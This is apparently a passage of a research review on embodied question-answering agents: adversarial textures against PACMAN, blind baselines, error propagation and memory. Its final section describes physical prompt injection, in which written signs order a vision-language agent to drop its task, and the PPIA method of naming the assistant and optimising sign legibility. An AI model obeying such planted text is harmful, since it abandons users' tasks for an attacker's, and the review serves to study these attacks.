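| Haze-like pattern | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

Repeated attempts could inflate these figures too, since a vision-language model may respond differently each time. But the black patch had the same query budget as the haze and caused far fewer failures in MapGPT, so chance can explain only part of the difference. Covering a region of the image affected HAMT more than adding noise or changing the brightness, while MapGPT was affected more by noise and brightness changes. If EQA agents built on vision-language models behave like MapGPT, dim light or a dirty lens may disrupt their routes more than an object that blocks part of the view.

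## What a fall in accuracy shows

In the 30-action setting, the attack by Liu and colleagues reduced PACMAN's accuracy from 44.19 to 4.26 per cent. What this fall shows about the agent's vision depends on how well a model can answer from the question alone. Emampoor (2022), in *There's a Microwave in the Hallway*, points out that pink refrigerators exist but are rare, so a model can often name a refrigerator's colour just by having learned that appliances are usually white or silver. An agent that could no longer make out what was in the room could therefore still answer some questions correctly.

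### Answering from the question alone

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* describes two programs that answer the EQA-v1 questions without entering the house. The simpler one looks for the same question in the training set or, failing that, the question that shares the most words with it, and gives the most common answer to that question. It gets 48.45 per cent of the test questions right. The other program turns each word into a list of 100 numbers, averages the lists and passes the result to a linear classifier, which picks an answer. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* gives this second program's accuracy as 50.34 per cent.

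PACMAN matched that figure only when it started ten actions from the target. Neural Modular Control, a later agent, beat the word-averaging program only from the closest start, where it scored 53.58 per cent. From farther away, both agents were less accurate than the program, which answers without seeing the house.

The dataset explains much of this. Although the test houses are new to the agent, 927 of the 933 test questions also appear in the training set. The entropy filter removed only the most predictable questions. According to *Shifting the Baseline*, half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" are "grey", so a program that always answers "grey" is right half the time. Yet if five other colours share the other half equally, the normalised entropy is 0.84, well above the filter's threshold of 0.5. With six possible colours, a question could pass the filter even if one colour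 made up 77 per cent of the answers.

*Shifting the Baseline* also measures what each input contributes by retraining PACMAN's answering module with one input replaced by zeros, which leaves the network's structure and size unchanged. Navigation was ideal, so the images were the last five frames of the shortest path to the object.

| Input to the answering module | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and images | 64.0% |
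| Question only | 48.8% |
| Images only | 44.2% |
| Neither (most common answer) | 19.8% |

The images-only model can pick out a prominent colour or recognise the type of room without receiving the question. That probably works well because the shortest path ends at the object the question is about. Adding the images to the question raised accuracy by 15.2 percentage points. In a similar test with ideal navigation, *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* reports 55.9 per cent for PACMAN's answering module, only 5.6 points above the word-averaging program.

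A blind program's accuracy also depends on the type of question. The word-averaging program answered 53.31 per cent of colour questions and 51.72 per cent of location questions correctly, but only 9.09 per cent of composition questions, which ask about an object's neighbours. Composition questions make up 2.44 per cent of the training questions, and their answers vary more. An accuracy of 5 per cent would therefore be striking for colour questions but unremarkable for composition questions.

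A dataset can be built to prevent this kind of guessing. The questions in IQUAD V1 are about whether a kitchen contains an object, how many there are, or whether one object is in another, and the objects were placed at random. A question-only model scored 41.7 per cent, the same as the simple baseline, while the full model scored over 88 per cent. On such a test, an agent that loses its visual information has few other clues to the answer.

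On EQA-v1, the distance travelled can help show whether a correct answer came from evidence. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* recommends reporting it alongside accuracy, and gives an example in which PACMAN answers correctly while still far from the target. In the 50-action setting, PACMAN ended 1.51 metres closer to its target on average, while the paper lists −0.44 metres for the blind program.

### Blinded or steered

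If an attack only removed visual information and the agent then relied on the question, its accuracy should be near the blind level of about 50 per cent. In the 30-action setting, that is higher than the 44.19 per cent PACMAN achieved in unaltered houses. Under Liu and colleagues' attack, PACMAN scored between 3 and 6 per cent. The altered surfaces must therefore have pushed it towards wrong answers, strongly enough to override what it had learned about which answers are common.

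One could object that this compares different questions and different models. The questions are a minor problem, since *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* and Liu and colleagues both describe a test set of 933 questions, and Liu and colleagues' figures for PACMAN in unaltered houses are within two percentage points of those published earlier. The difference in models is more serious. The blind programs learned to answer without images, whereas PACMAN learned to combine image features with every question and cannot switch to the question alone when the images become useless.

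Ilinykh, Emampoor and Dobnik (2022), in *Look and Answer the Question*, measured how much this matters. They used the same kind of answering module on a later EQA dataset built from Matterport3D scans of real houses. Some versions of the module never had useful images. Another was trained on normal images but given useless ones at test time: views of a different room or house, black frames, or random noise.

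| Images in training | Images in the test | All questions | Colour questions that name no room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 38.0% | 52.8% |
| None | None | 36.2% | 52.2% |
| Black | Black | 32.3% | 47.8% |
| Normal | From another place | 26.6% | 30.7% |
| Normal | Black | 24.6% | 21.7% |
| Normal | Random noise | 21.1% | 19.4% |

The model that had learned to use images did worse with useless images than the models that had never had images. Accuracy can therefore fall well below that of a blind model even when no attacker is steering the answers. The drop from 38.0 to 21.1 per cent is a loss of almost half the correct answers, although Ilinykh and colleagues conclude that disturbing the images has little effect overall.

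So 50 per cent is too high a reference point for a blinded PACMAN. In the Matterport3D experiment, the model kept between 56 and 70 per cent of its original accuracy when given useless images. If PACMAN lost the same proportion in the 30-action setting, it would score between about 25 and 31 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because the two datasets differ and the Matterport3D model may have made little use of its images. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what answer frequencies would produce by chance, was close to zero even with normal images.

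Liu and colleagues provide better evidence by testing PACMAN itself on 110 questions in five houses, with the agent starting ten actions from the target. The agent answered 22.14 per cent of the questions correctly with random noise on the chosen objects, and 5.67 per cent with optimised textures. The agent and the houses were the same in both conditions, so differences between models or datasets cannot explain the gap.

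The evidence therefore still supports the conclusion that the attack steers the agent, though by a smaller margin than the blind baselines suggest. But low accuracy does not show which wrong answers the agent was steered towards. If the attack made PACMAN choose at random among its 172 possible answers, it would be right about 0.6 per cent of the time. It would also score very low if it gave the same rare answer to every question. In Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent usually replaced one colour with another or one room with another, which is evidence against both possibilities, but these are a handful of selected cases. A full count of the wrong answers would resolve the question, as would an attack aimed at a particular wrong answer, like the one Athalye and colleagues used on an image classifier.

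### Blind scores on newer tests

Language models know a great deal about homes before they see one, so newer EQA tests have the same problem. OpenEQA contains open-ended questions about scanned buildings. In its active version the agent explores, and in its memory version it answers from a recorded walk. A language model compares each answer with a reference answer, and the ratings become a score from 0 to 100. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis Graph Refinement*, list these results:

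| System | Active version, 184 questions | Memory version |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without images | 35.9 | 35.5 |
| Language model with captions of the frames | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Their own agent | 55.9 | 58.3 |
| People | not listed | 86.8 |

If an attack lowered the agent's score from 55.9 to 36, it might only have made the images useless. Only a score well below 36 would suggest that the attack steered the agent toward wrong answers, and even then the experimenter would need to check how the agent responds to black or mismatched images. The blind scores, measured without images, come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A newer model may guess better, so a study should measure the blind score of the model it attacks. Multiple-choice tests also need a blind baseline, because random guessing among four options is right 25 per cent of the time and knowledge of typical homes raises that figure.

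Two studies look at the same problem in 3D language models, which take a scan of an object or room as input. These models do not explore and the studies do not attack them, so this is evidence from a related task. In *Revisiting 3D LLM Benchmarks*, Jin, He and Yang (2025) gave ordinary vision-language models flat pictures of the scans. On one test about single objects, GPT-4o scored 58.1, compared with 43.2 for the best 3D model. On SQA3D, a test about rooms, GPT-4o answered 44.8 per cent of questions correctly when given a view from above, compared with 52.6 per cent for the best 3D model. They also found that many room questions needed only common sense, so a model could do well with a picture taken from an irrelevant viewpoint. They recommend asking about details that go against common sense.

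Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?*, wrote questions for which the scan gives no simple answer. Some are ambiguous, some ask about things the scan does not cover, and others contain a false assumption. The best of six existing models passed on 61.22 per cent of ordinary questions and 40.94 per cent of these harder ones. In one example, which used a scan of a room with a table, two of three models correctly said there was no unicorn on the table. When asked what colour the unicorn was, those two answered "white" and the third answered "pink".

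Zhao and colleagues then trained models on such questions and removed the scans at test time. Accuracy on the harder questions fell from between 68.6 and 75.1 per cent to about 33 per cent. The trained models clearly used the scans, but they could still answer about a third of these questions from the wording alone. Zhao and colleagues also edited scenes while keeping the question fixed, for example by removing the keyboards from a room before asking about them. Such edits would be useful alongside an attack, because an agent that changes its answer when the evidence changes is using what it sees, which gives an attacker something to exploit.

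### What a sound comparison needs

Random noise is the most direct control for an adversarial texture, because it shows how much accuracy falls merely because the objects look strange. But the noise has to be comparable to the attack. Liu and colleagues' noise had a standard deviation of 0.38 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, while their attack could change a pixel by at most 32 levels out of 255, or 0.125. The noise was three times as strong but lowered accuracy much less, which at first makes the attack look even more effective.

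But the noise was added to the objects, while the attack's limit applies to the rendered image. When a distant pixel blends several texels, independent noise partly cancels out. If a pixel averages nine texels equally, the standard deviation falls by a factor of three, to about 0.127, which is close to the attack's limit. An optimised pattern can avoid this loss because neighbouring texels change together. A fair control would therefore use noise that matches the attack's strength and coarseness after rendering. Another good control would be a texture of the same strength optimised for a different question in a different house, since it would still look like an attack.

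Each altered scene also needs an unaltered counterpart with the same questions, starting points and renderer. Liu and colleagues' tests of noise and of new starting points both lack one. The change of starting point was fairly mild, though. They took each new point from another question, and only 45 of the 99 were in a different room from the original. The new and original points were 2.47 units apart on average, presumably metres.

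Small samples limit what the remaining differences can show. Liu and colleagues report that PACMAN answered 6.05 per cent of 99 questions correctly from the original starting points and 8.19 per cent from the new ones. These figures correspond to about 6 and 8 correct answers. (They do not match whole numbers exactly, so they may be averages over several runs.) A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions, the Wilson interval, which works well for small shares, is

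$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 6 out of 99, $\hat p$ is 0.061 and the formula gives $0.077 \pm 0.049$.

| Condition | Correct answers out of 99 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scene, original start | 6 | 6.1% | 2.8–12.6% |
| Altered scene, new start | 8 | 8.1% | 4.2–15.1% |
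| Unaltered scene, original start | 51 | 51.5% | 41.8–61.1% |

The intervals for the two altered conditions overlap almost completely. Both conditions use the same 99 questions, so we can also compare them question by question. In the case most favourable to a real difference, two wrong answers became right and no right answer became wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, both would still go in the same direction half the time. The data therefore provide no good evidence that a new starting point weakens the attack. The attack itself clearly works, because the interval for the unaltered scene is far above the other two.

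Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula treats the 99 questions as independent, but they come from only five houses, and questions about one house share its furniture and lighting. If results in the same house have a modest correlation of 0.05, the sample, with about 20 questions per house, gives about as much information as 51 independent questions. The interval for the original start then widens to between 2.1 and 16.2 per cent. Adding houses would narrow the interval more than adding questions about the same five. The navigation results also suggest that the choice of houses matters. From ten actions away, the attacked agent ended 1.06 metres from its target on the full test set and 1.39 metres from it in the five houses of the noise test.

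The main experiment is much more precise. If the 4.26 per cent represents 40 of the 933 test questions, the interval runs from 3.2 to 5.8 per cent, without allowing for questions that share a house. Small differences between agents still mean little. From ten actions away, PACMAN scored 6.17 per cent under attack and VIS-VGG, which uses a different image encoder, scored 6.33 per cent, a difference of one or two questions.

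Finally, a study should test several limits on how visible the change may be. Liu and colleagues tested only one limit, 32 levels, both with the agents and with the people who tried to name the altered objects, so their results don't show whether the attack needs all 32 levels or would work almost as well with four. Plotting accuracy against the limit would show this. The curve would start at the accuracy without any change, and steering would begin where the curve dropped below the score for matched noise. Such curves would also make it easier to compare studies that allow changes of different sizes. At the highest limits, the experimenter would have to check that the reference answer is still correct.

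### When the question is wrong

Robustness can also mean coping with a mistaken user. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *NoisyEQA*, left the scenes alone and put errors into 500 questions. They call these errors noise and divide them into four types:

- **Latent hallucination noise.** The question is about something that does not exist, such as the location of a vase in a home without one.
- **Memory noise.** The user misremembers an object's position, colour, shape, number or material, for example by asking about the vase in the bedroom when it is in the living room.
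- **Perception noise.** The user mistakes one object for another, as someone might without their glasses. To produce such errors, Wu and colleagues blurred the scene with random noise, had a vision-language model describe it, and used its mistakes. In one case, a sofa became "the bed near the television".
- **Semantic noise.** The user names a related but incorrect object, such as a stove instead of a fireplace.

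They tested two agents, one built on Llama 2 and one on GPT-4o. Each answered from the stored view in which it was most confident. They also tried instructing the agents to check the question against the image step by step, first for the objects, then for their properties and functions. A language model rated every answer from 1 to 5. A rating of at least 3 meant the agent had detected the error, and a rating of at least 4 meant it had corrected it. The table gives the average ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. For memory noise, it gives the lowest and highest scores among the five properties.

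| Type of noise | Llama 2 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with step-by-step check | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent hallucination | 6.08 | 51.59 | 87.60 | 91.67 |
| Memory | 12.07–20.00 | 12.90–25.00 | 39.96–63.00 | 95.16–99.00 |
| Perception | 12.86 | 27.14 | 45.00 | 85.71 |
| Semantic | 22.45 | 25.00 | 51.02 | 93.87 |

GPT-4o was much better at noticing that an object was missing than that a real object was wrongly described. Wu and colleagues suggest that the second task requires more detailed reasoning. Overall, the GPT-4o agent noticed 46.2 per cent of the errors and corrected 17.4 per cent. A short reminder that the question might be wrong raised these figures to 79.0 and 42.0 per cent, slightly better than the step-by-step check. People noticed 97.6 per cent and corrected 93.4 per cent.

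The rescaled rating that Wu and colleagues call "accuracy" is not the share of correct answers. A rating of 2 becomes 25 points, so an agent that received a 2 for every answer would score 25 without noticing any errors. This explains how the Llama 2 agent could score over 20 on semantic noise while noticing only 3.0 per cent of errors across the whole test. The detection and correction rates are easier to interpret.

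These results show that the wording of a question can outweigh intact visual evidence, much as the blind baselines show that wording can replace it. They do not measure resistance to an altered room. An agent told to look for errors may also begin to object to sound questions, which this test cannot detect because none of its 500 questions is sound. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this risk is real. When they trained a model to handle faulty questions without also giving it practice on ordinary ones, its accuracy on faulty and otherwise unanswerable questions rose from 68.6 to 77.1 per cent, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 79.2 to 68.5 per cent.

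## How navigation and recognition errors combine

An agent can answer wrongly because it never found the evidence, or because it found the evidence and misread it. It can also guess correctly without finding anything. Overall accuracy is therefore a weighted average of two accuracies:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{reach})\,P(\text{correct} \mid \text{reach}) + P(\text{not reach})\,P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not reach})$$

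Here "reach" means that the agent has the necessary evidence in the images it uses to answer. With $r$ for the probability of reaching the evidence, $A_{\text{reach}}$ for accuracy when the agent does and $A_{\text{lost}}$ for accuracy when it does not, this becomes

$$A = A_{\text{lost}} + r\,(A_{\text{reach}} - A_{\text{lost}})$$

The value of a good route depends on how much more accurately the agent answers by looking than by guessing. If guessing works nearly as well, an attack on the route does little harm.

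### What a failed route costs

For EQA-v1, *Shifting the Baseline* gives an accuracy of roughly 64 per cent with ideal navigation and 49 per cent from the question alone. The table compares these figures with an invented test on which guessing succeeds only 5 per cent of the time.

| Episodes in which the agent reaches the evidence | Accuracy if guessing scores 49% | Accuracy if guessing scores 5% |
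|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 56.5% | 34.5% |
| 0% | 49.0% | 5.0% |

An attacker who kept the agent away from every target would lower its accuracy by only 15 points on EQA-v1, but by 59 points on the other test.

PACMAN's accuracy when lost must be below 49 per cent. If it answered 64 per cent of questions correctly when navigation succeeded and 49 per cent when lost, its overall accuracy could not fall below 49 per cent, yet Liu and colleagues measured 39.94 per cent in unaltered houses when the agent started 50 actions away. The images PACMAN still receives when lost may mislead it. If it answered 30 per cent of questions correctly when lost, complete navigation failure would lower its accuracy by 34 points.

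Scoring rules also affect how much damage an attack does. Guo and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the agent never stops or uses up its budget, so an agent that keeps searching cannot benefit from a lucky guess. Under this rule, an attacker may do more damage by making the agent wander than by making it stop early. If agents that got lost never scored, SuperNav-1.5's accuracy of 87.33 per cent would be the product of $r$ and $A_{\text{reach}}$, so neither could be lower than that.

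In a more recent comparison by Garg and colleagues, their agent scored 45.5 per cent without reaching any target. The model behind it scored 57.4 per cent when given selected images from a replayed reference route. The questions concern things seen along the way, so the 11.9-point gap reflects the missing observations more than the failure to reach the target. The gap varied widely between types of question.

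| Question | No images | Agent's own route | Replayed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an object appear? | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Which room was it in? | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| Which object came first? | 43.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
| Did an object leave the view? | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| How many rooms did the robot enter? | 28.4% | 32.8% | 68.1% |
| All eight types | 45.4% | 45.5% | 57.4% |

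The agent's overall score almost equals the score without images, but only because large differences cancel out. With its own images, the agent was less accurate on the first two question types and more accurate on the next two. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the model without images received the name of the target room, a useful hint for questions about rooms.

Two faults in the replay also affect the results in the table. For questions about objects leaving the view, the selected images often omitted the moment when the object was gone. For questions about the number of rooms, the number of images equalled the correct answer in 69 of 116 cases, so a model could score 59.5 per cent by counting images. The first type of question is cleaner evidence that the route matters, with a gain of about 31 points.

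### When two attacks get in each other's way

An attack on navigation can reduce the effect of an attack on recognition, because the recognition attack matters only when the agent reaches the evidence. In a hypothetical example, an agent normally reaches the evidence in 80 per cent of episodes and answers 64 per cent of questions correctly in those episodes. One attack halves the share of episodes in which it reaches the evidence, to 40 per cent. Another does not affect navigation but lowers accuracy at the evidence to 40 per cent. The example assumes that neither attack changes accuracy in episodes where the agent fails to reach the evidence.

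| Attack | Accuracy if guessing scores 49% | Accuracy if guessing scores 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 52.2% |
| Route only | 55.0% | 28.6% |
| Answer only | 41.8% | 33.0% |
| Both | 45.4% | 19.0% |

When the agent guesses well, attacking both its navigation and its answer does less damage than attacking the answer alone. The lost agent never sees the misleading object and guesses correctly 49 per cent of the time, compared with the 40 per cent it would score if it reached the target. When the agent guesses poorly, the two attacks together do more damage than either does alone.

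In both columns, the combined loss is 9.6 points smaller than the sum of the separate losses. If a prime marks a value under attack, the difference is

$$(r - r')\,(A_{\text{reach}} - A'_{\text{reach}}) = 0.4 \times 0.24 = 0.096$$

The attacks overlap in episodes where the agent gets lost but would otherwise have misread the evidence.

### Missed detections and failed searches

Errors can also cancel during a single search, because the agent has many chances to see its target. Chen and colleagues compared a partly transparent patch with a texture covering the whole surface, which they call camouflage, for hiding a television from an agent's object detector. SPL, which is higher for more direct routes, is given here as a percentage.

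| Television | Sampled views in which the detector missed it | Successful searches | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19.01% | 100% | 63.03 |
| Camouflage | 85.12% | 100% | 56.37 |
| Patch | 98.35% | 60% | 14.81 |

The camouflage hid the television in most views and did not prevent a single successful search. A simple model shows how this can happen. If the detector misses the television with probability $m$ in each view, the views are independent and one detection is enough, then the chance of success after $n$ views is

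$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - m^n$$

For the patch, $m$ is 0.9835, and a success rate of 60 per cent requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.4}{\ln 0.9835} \approx 55$$

With the same 55 views, the model predicts a success rate of 99.99 per cent for the camouflage, so it reproduces both results. The miss rates differ by only 13 percentage points, but the detector found the television nine times as often under the camouflage (14.88 per cent of views compared with 1.65 per cent).

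The estimate of 55 views is very uncertain. If there were 121 sampled views, as the percentages suggest, the detector found the patched television in two of them. One more detection would change the estimate to about 37 views, and one fewer would change it to about 110.

The views are not independent. Consecutive frames show the television from almost the same position, so a detector that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. On some routes, every view may come from an angle at which the patch works well. The sampled cameras all pointed at the television's centre, whereas a searching agent may see it at the edge of the image or behind furniture. A missed detection can also make the agent turn away and lose its remaining chances to recognise the television.

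In one search illustrated by Chen and colleagues, the agent had not detected its target after 499 steps. If each step gave an independent 1.65 per cent chance of detection, about one search in 4,000 would fail for that long. The target was certainly out of view at some steps, but a long run of similar views would also make such a failure much more likely.

Missed detections slow a search before they cause it to fail, as the SPL column shows. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful searches, which fell from 63 per cent to about 25 per cent under the patch. With a tighter limit on steps, some of those long searches would have failed.

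An attack that causes false detections may need to succeed in only one view to end a search at the wrong place, whereas an attack that hides an object must succeed in nearly every view. If the agent mistakes an altered cabinet for the television in 2 per cent of views, it will make at least one false detection in 67 per cent of searches that include 55 independent views.

An agent that answers from a few final frames has fewer chances to recover. With five independent views, at least one would show a detectable television in 55 per cent of episodes under the camouflage and in 8 per cent under the patch. The camouflage could therefore spoil many answers even though it did not prevent any search. PACMAN is in some ways more vulnerable than this calculation suggests, because its last five frames overlap heavily and it averages them, so one clear view may not outweigh four misleading ones.

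### One misreading leads to another

The calculation above treats the agent's views as fixed, but each misreading can change what the agent sees next. Suppose it looks into the living room for the chessboard, mistakes the altered sofa for a bed and leaves. Its next views show the hallway and the kitchen, so it never gets a second look at the sofa, which might have corrected the mistake. This can happen even to an agent without memory, because the earlier mistake has put it in the wrong place.

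Several studies from 2026 examined how ordinary errors spread. None tested an attack, so they cannot show how often an altered object would start a chain of errors.

In *Uni-LaViRA*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted an agent's failures from 1,800 trials across six tests, including 300 EQA trials. The agent uses one model to choose a direction and another to choose a point in the image to walk towards.

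| Failure | Trials | Share of failures | Average distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early at the wrong target | 319 | 45.8% | 11.0 m |
| Reached the goal but did not stop | 172 | 24.7% | 3.7 m |
| Gave a wrong answer (EQA only) | 136 | 19.5% | not listed |
| Came close but stopped short | 48 | 6.9% | 4.1 m |
| Wandered and got lost | 22 | 3.2% | 9.5 m |

Outside EQA, the first two categories account for 491 of 561 failures (about 88 per cent). In both, the agent misjudged whether it had arrived. Ding and colleagues suggest that the early stops came from misread instructions, wrong landmarks or objects that resembled the target. Many failures that look like navigation errors may therefore have begun as recognition errors. However, Ding and colleagues sorted the failures by where the agent ended up and how far it had travelled, which does not establish the cause.

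The table is even less informative about EQA. An accuracy of 54.7 per cent over 300 trials means 136 wrong answers, the same number the table lists under "wrong answer". That category therefore includes every EQA failure, even those in which the agent may have searched the wrong room. Ding and colleagues say that most EQA failures happened at the final answer, for example when the model mistook dark brown furniture for black, but the table cannot confirm this.

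*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used a more informative method, assigning each failure to the earliest stage that made success impossible. Its agent performs household tasks by first exploring and recording the relevant objects, then planning from that record alone. In some cases the agent failed to notice a small object, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop. The plan then failed because the object was missing from the record, though someone who looked only at the end of the episode might have blamed the planner.

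Missing or incorrect records caused failures in about 2.3 per cent of tasks in one simulator and 4.5 per cent in the other. In the second simulator, only 1.0 per cent of tasks failed even though the record was usable. An agent built this way depends heavily on its first reading of the scene, which could make that reading an attractive target for attackers.

The camera can also record evidence that the agent does not use. *GG-Nav* (2026) reports that a navigation target sometimes appeared in frames recorded between two decisions, where the simplest version of the agent could not use it. Such an episode should not count as reaching the evidence in the accuracy formula.

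If errors build on one another, longer routes should be harder. *NavVerse* (2026) found that the strongest agents succeeded less often on the longest third of routes in each of three navigation tasks, and attributed this partly to compounding errors. Long routes may also be harder for other reasons. In Garg and colleagues' test, the advantage of replaying the reference route was 12.0 points for routes through one room, 8.0 for two, 10.0 for three, and 17.5 for four or more. The advantage was largest on the longest routes, but it did not grow steadily, and the mix of questions also varied.

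### False entries in memory

When an agent has memory, an error can persist after the view that caused it is gone. *Hypothesis Graph Refinement* (Chen et al.) studies an agent that predicts what lies beyond the edge of the explored area. The agent stores each prediction in a graph, along with any further predictions that depend on it.

In one example, an agent was looking for a television in a living room. At step 12 it mistook a large mirror for the entrance to another room and added a couch and a television to its memory. It reached the mirror at step 15. The agent checks each prediction against the room type, appearance and objects it finds, and combines the differences into a score. Here the score was 0.72, above the limit of 0.5, so the agent deleted the imagined room and everything it had inferred from it.

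Over 2,780 navigation tasks, the agent made 4,712 predictions and later rejected 1,247 of them. In 342 of these cases, the rejected prediction had already led to other predictions, and the agent deleted an average of 2.8 additional entries per case, or about 960 in total.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much these errors affected scores on the two versions of OpenEQA, one in which the agent explores and one in which it answers from a recorded walk.

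| What the agent deletes | Agent explores | Recorded walk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but it lowers its confidence in the false entry | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| The false entry | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| The false entry and everything derived from it | 55.9 | 58.3 |

Deleting only the original mistake produced about half of the improvement, so the entries derived from it seem to do harm too. On the recorded walk, where the route is fixed, full correction still raised the score by 5.4 points, compared with 6.3 when the agent explored. This suggests that false entries harm answers directly as well as by affecting the agent's route. However, the two tests use different questions, and the exploration test has only 184, so small differences between the columns mean little.

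Mirrors and glass caused 67 per cent of the rejected predictions, and misidentified artwork caused another 18 per cent. An attacker could hang a picture more easily than retexture a sofa, but the study did not test pictures chosen to mislead the agent. Error correction might fail against an attack, because the agent may misread the altered object again when it arrives to check.

A false entry can do more damage if the agent keeps its memory between questions. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (Cai, Janga and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on a series of questions in each building, first clearing their memory after every question and then keeping it.

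| Agent | What it stores | Accuracy, memory cleared | Accuracy, memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreEQA | Map of walkable and unexplored space | 43.8% | 46.5% |
| MemoryEQA | Separate images with positions and descriptions | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| 3D-Mem | Images tied to a shared 3D map | 25.5% | 58.8% |
| UniNavid | The model's internal state | 36.4% | 37.3% |

3D-Mem benefited far more than the others, and it also travelled 53.3 per cent less. An agent that relies this much on its memory may also be harmed most by a false entry. Most buildings had 10 to 13 questions, so if the agent recorded an altered sofa as a bed during the first question, the error could affect up to a dozen later answers even if the agent never saw the sofa again.

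Ordinary errors already persist in this agent. When the other research group ran 3D-Mem on navigation tasks, 18.7 per cent of its revisits were to areas it had made wrong predictions about, compared with 4.2 per cent for the agent that deleted false entries. The two agents differ in other ways, so error correction may not account for the whole gap.

Cai and colleagues warn that an agent with poorly organised memory may stop early in a familiar area without finding the evidence, so a shorter route does not always mean that memory is helping. An attack could cause such an early stop by making a new room look familiar, although their experiments do not test that.

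### An experiment to separate the effects

To measure the damage to the route and the damage to the answer separately, an experimenter has to control which parts of the agent see the altered objects. A simulator makes this possible because it can render every view with both the original and the altered surfaces. PACMAN suits this test well because its navigation and answering modules are separate.

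| Condition | Images for navigation | Images for answering | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Original | Original | Normal accuracy |
| Route only | Altered | Original | Damage from a changed route |
| Answer only | Original | Altered | Damage from misreading on the normal route |
| Both | Altered | Altered | Damage from the full attack |
| Placed at target, no attack | None | Original | Accuracy when the evidence is in view |
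| Placed at target, attack | None | Altered | Misreading when the evidence is in view |

In the last two conditions, the agent needs a clear view of the evidence, and the end of the shortest path does not always provide one. In every condition, the experimenter should record whether the evidence appears in the images used for the answer, which gives $r$ directly.

If an agent uses one model for everything, the experimenter could record its route, redraw the images from that route with the other set of surfaces, and then ask for an answer. The map and notes of an agent with a lasting memory may already contain errors from the altered views, so the experimenter would have to rebuild that memory from the redrawn images along the same route.

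In the invented example above, the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses because the attacks overlapped. A combined loss larger than the sum would mean that the attacks reinforce each other. This could happen if the changed route took the agent past altered objects that mislead it more than those near the target.

Garg and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied only the evidence. Their experiment had no attacker, but it is a useful model. The faults they found in their replay also suggest that the number of images should not reveal the answer, and that the images should include the view needed to answer the question.

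Liu and colleagues partly separated navigation errors from recognition errors. Their main results include distances for the stop attack and accuracy for the attack on answering, but not accuracy under the stop attack, the result of combining the two attacks, or a condition in which the agent starts at the target. Their attack on answering also differs from the "answer only" condition because the agent navigated through the altered house before it answered, so some of the lost accuracy may come from a changed route.

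The ten-action setting starts the agent closest to the target, about 1.15 metres away. Under attack, the agent kept 12 per cent of its original accuracy in this setting, compared with 10 per cent in the 30-action setting and 9 per cent in the 50-action setting. If navigation errors caused most of the damage, the attack should have been much weaker at the closest start. The small difference points to recognition errors as the main cause, although an agent one metre from an object can still face the wrong way.

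The accuracy formula supports the same conclusion. If an attack changes only $r$, accuracy cannot fall below the lower of $A_{\text{reach}}$ and $A_{\text{lost}}$. A changed route alone could therefore explain an accuracy of about 4 per cent only if PACMAN answered almost every question wrongly when it was lost and looking at unaltered surfaces.

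## Attacks on agents built on vision-language models

PACMAN was not trained to read, and its image encoder processed a word on a wall like any other visual pattern. A vision-language model can read the word and may act on it. An attacker can exploit this by writing on a surface the agent will see, without gradients, a renderer or access to the model's weights.

In physical prompt injection, the text may instruct the model to drop its task and give a particular reply, or it may simply state something false. A false statement alone, such as a nameplate reading "library" on a living-room door, may be enough to make the agent name the wrong room.

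Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, distinguish such signs from altered textures by what goes wrong first. An altered texture makes the model misperceive the scene, whereas the model can read a sign correctly and still give its text too much authority. A better image encoder may therefore help against altered textures but make signs more effective, because the model can read them from farther away.

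An agent cannot ignore all text, because some of it is useful. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of a notice that a microwave oven is out of use, which a household robot should heed. They call the conflict between useful and misleading signs "trust boundary confusion", and they tested seven models on it, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Text often influenced fewer than 10 per cent of decisions in models that read it well, so reading ability is a poor guide to whether a model will obey a sign. Models with stronger spatial perception followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones.

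### PPIA: legible text in a conspicuous place

Ling, Hu and colleagues introduced an attack called PPIA in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. The attacker knows the assistant's name but does not know what the user will ask and cannot try out texts on the target system. The name made a difference in a small test, in which the researchers told four models that their name was Nova and asked them to count stoplights. A written order diverted two of the models when it included no name, none when it was addressed to someone else, and all four when it was addressed to Nova.

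The attack starts with a language model that writes a pool of candidate texts, 100 in the main example. The attacker then looks for the most legible one offline. Software places each candidate on an everyday object, such as a paper bag, and pastes the object into a picture of the scene $K$ times, with random positions, sizes and rotations. A separate model, Llama 3.2 11B, tries to read the text back. Slightly simplified, the score of a text $P$ with $m$ words is

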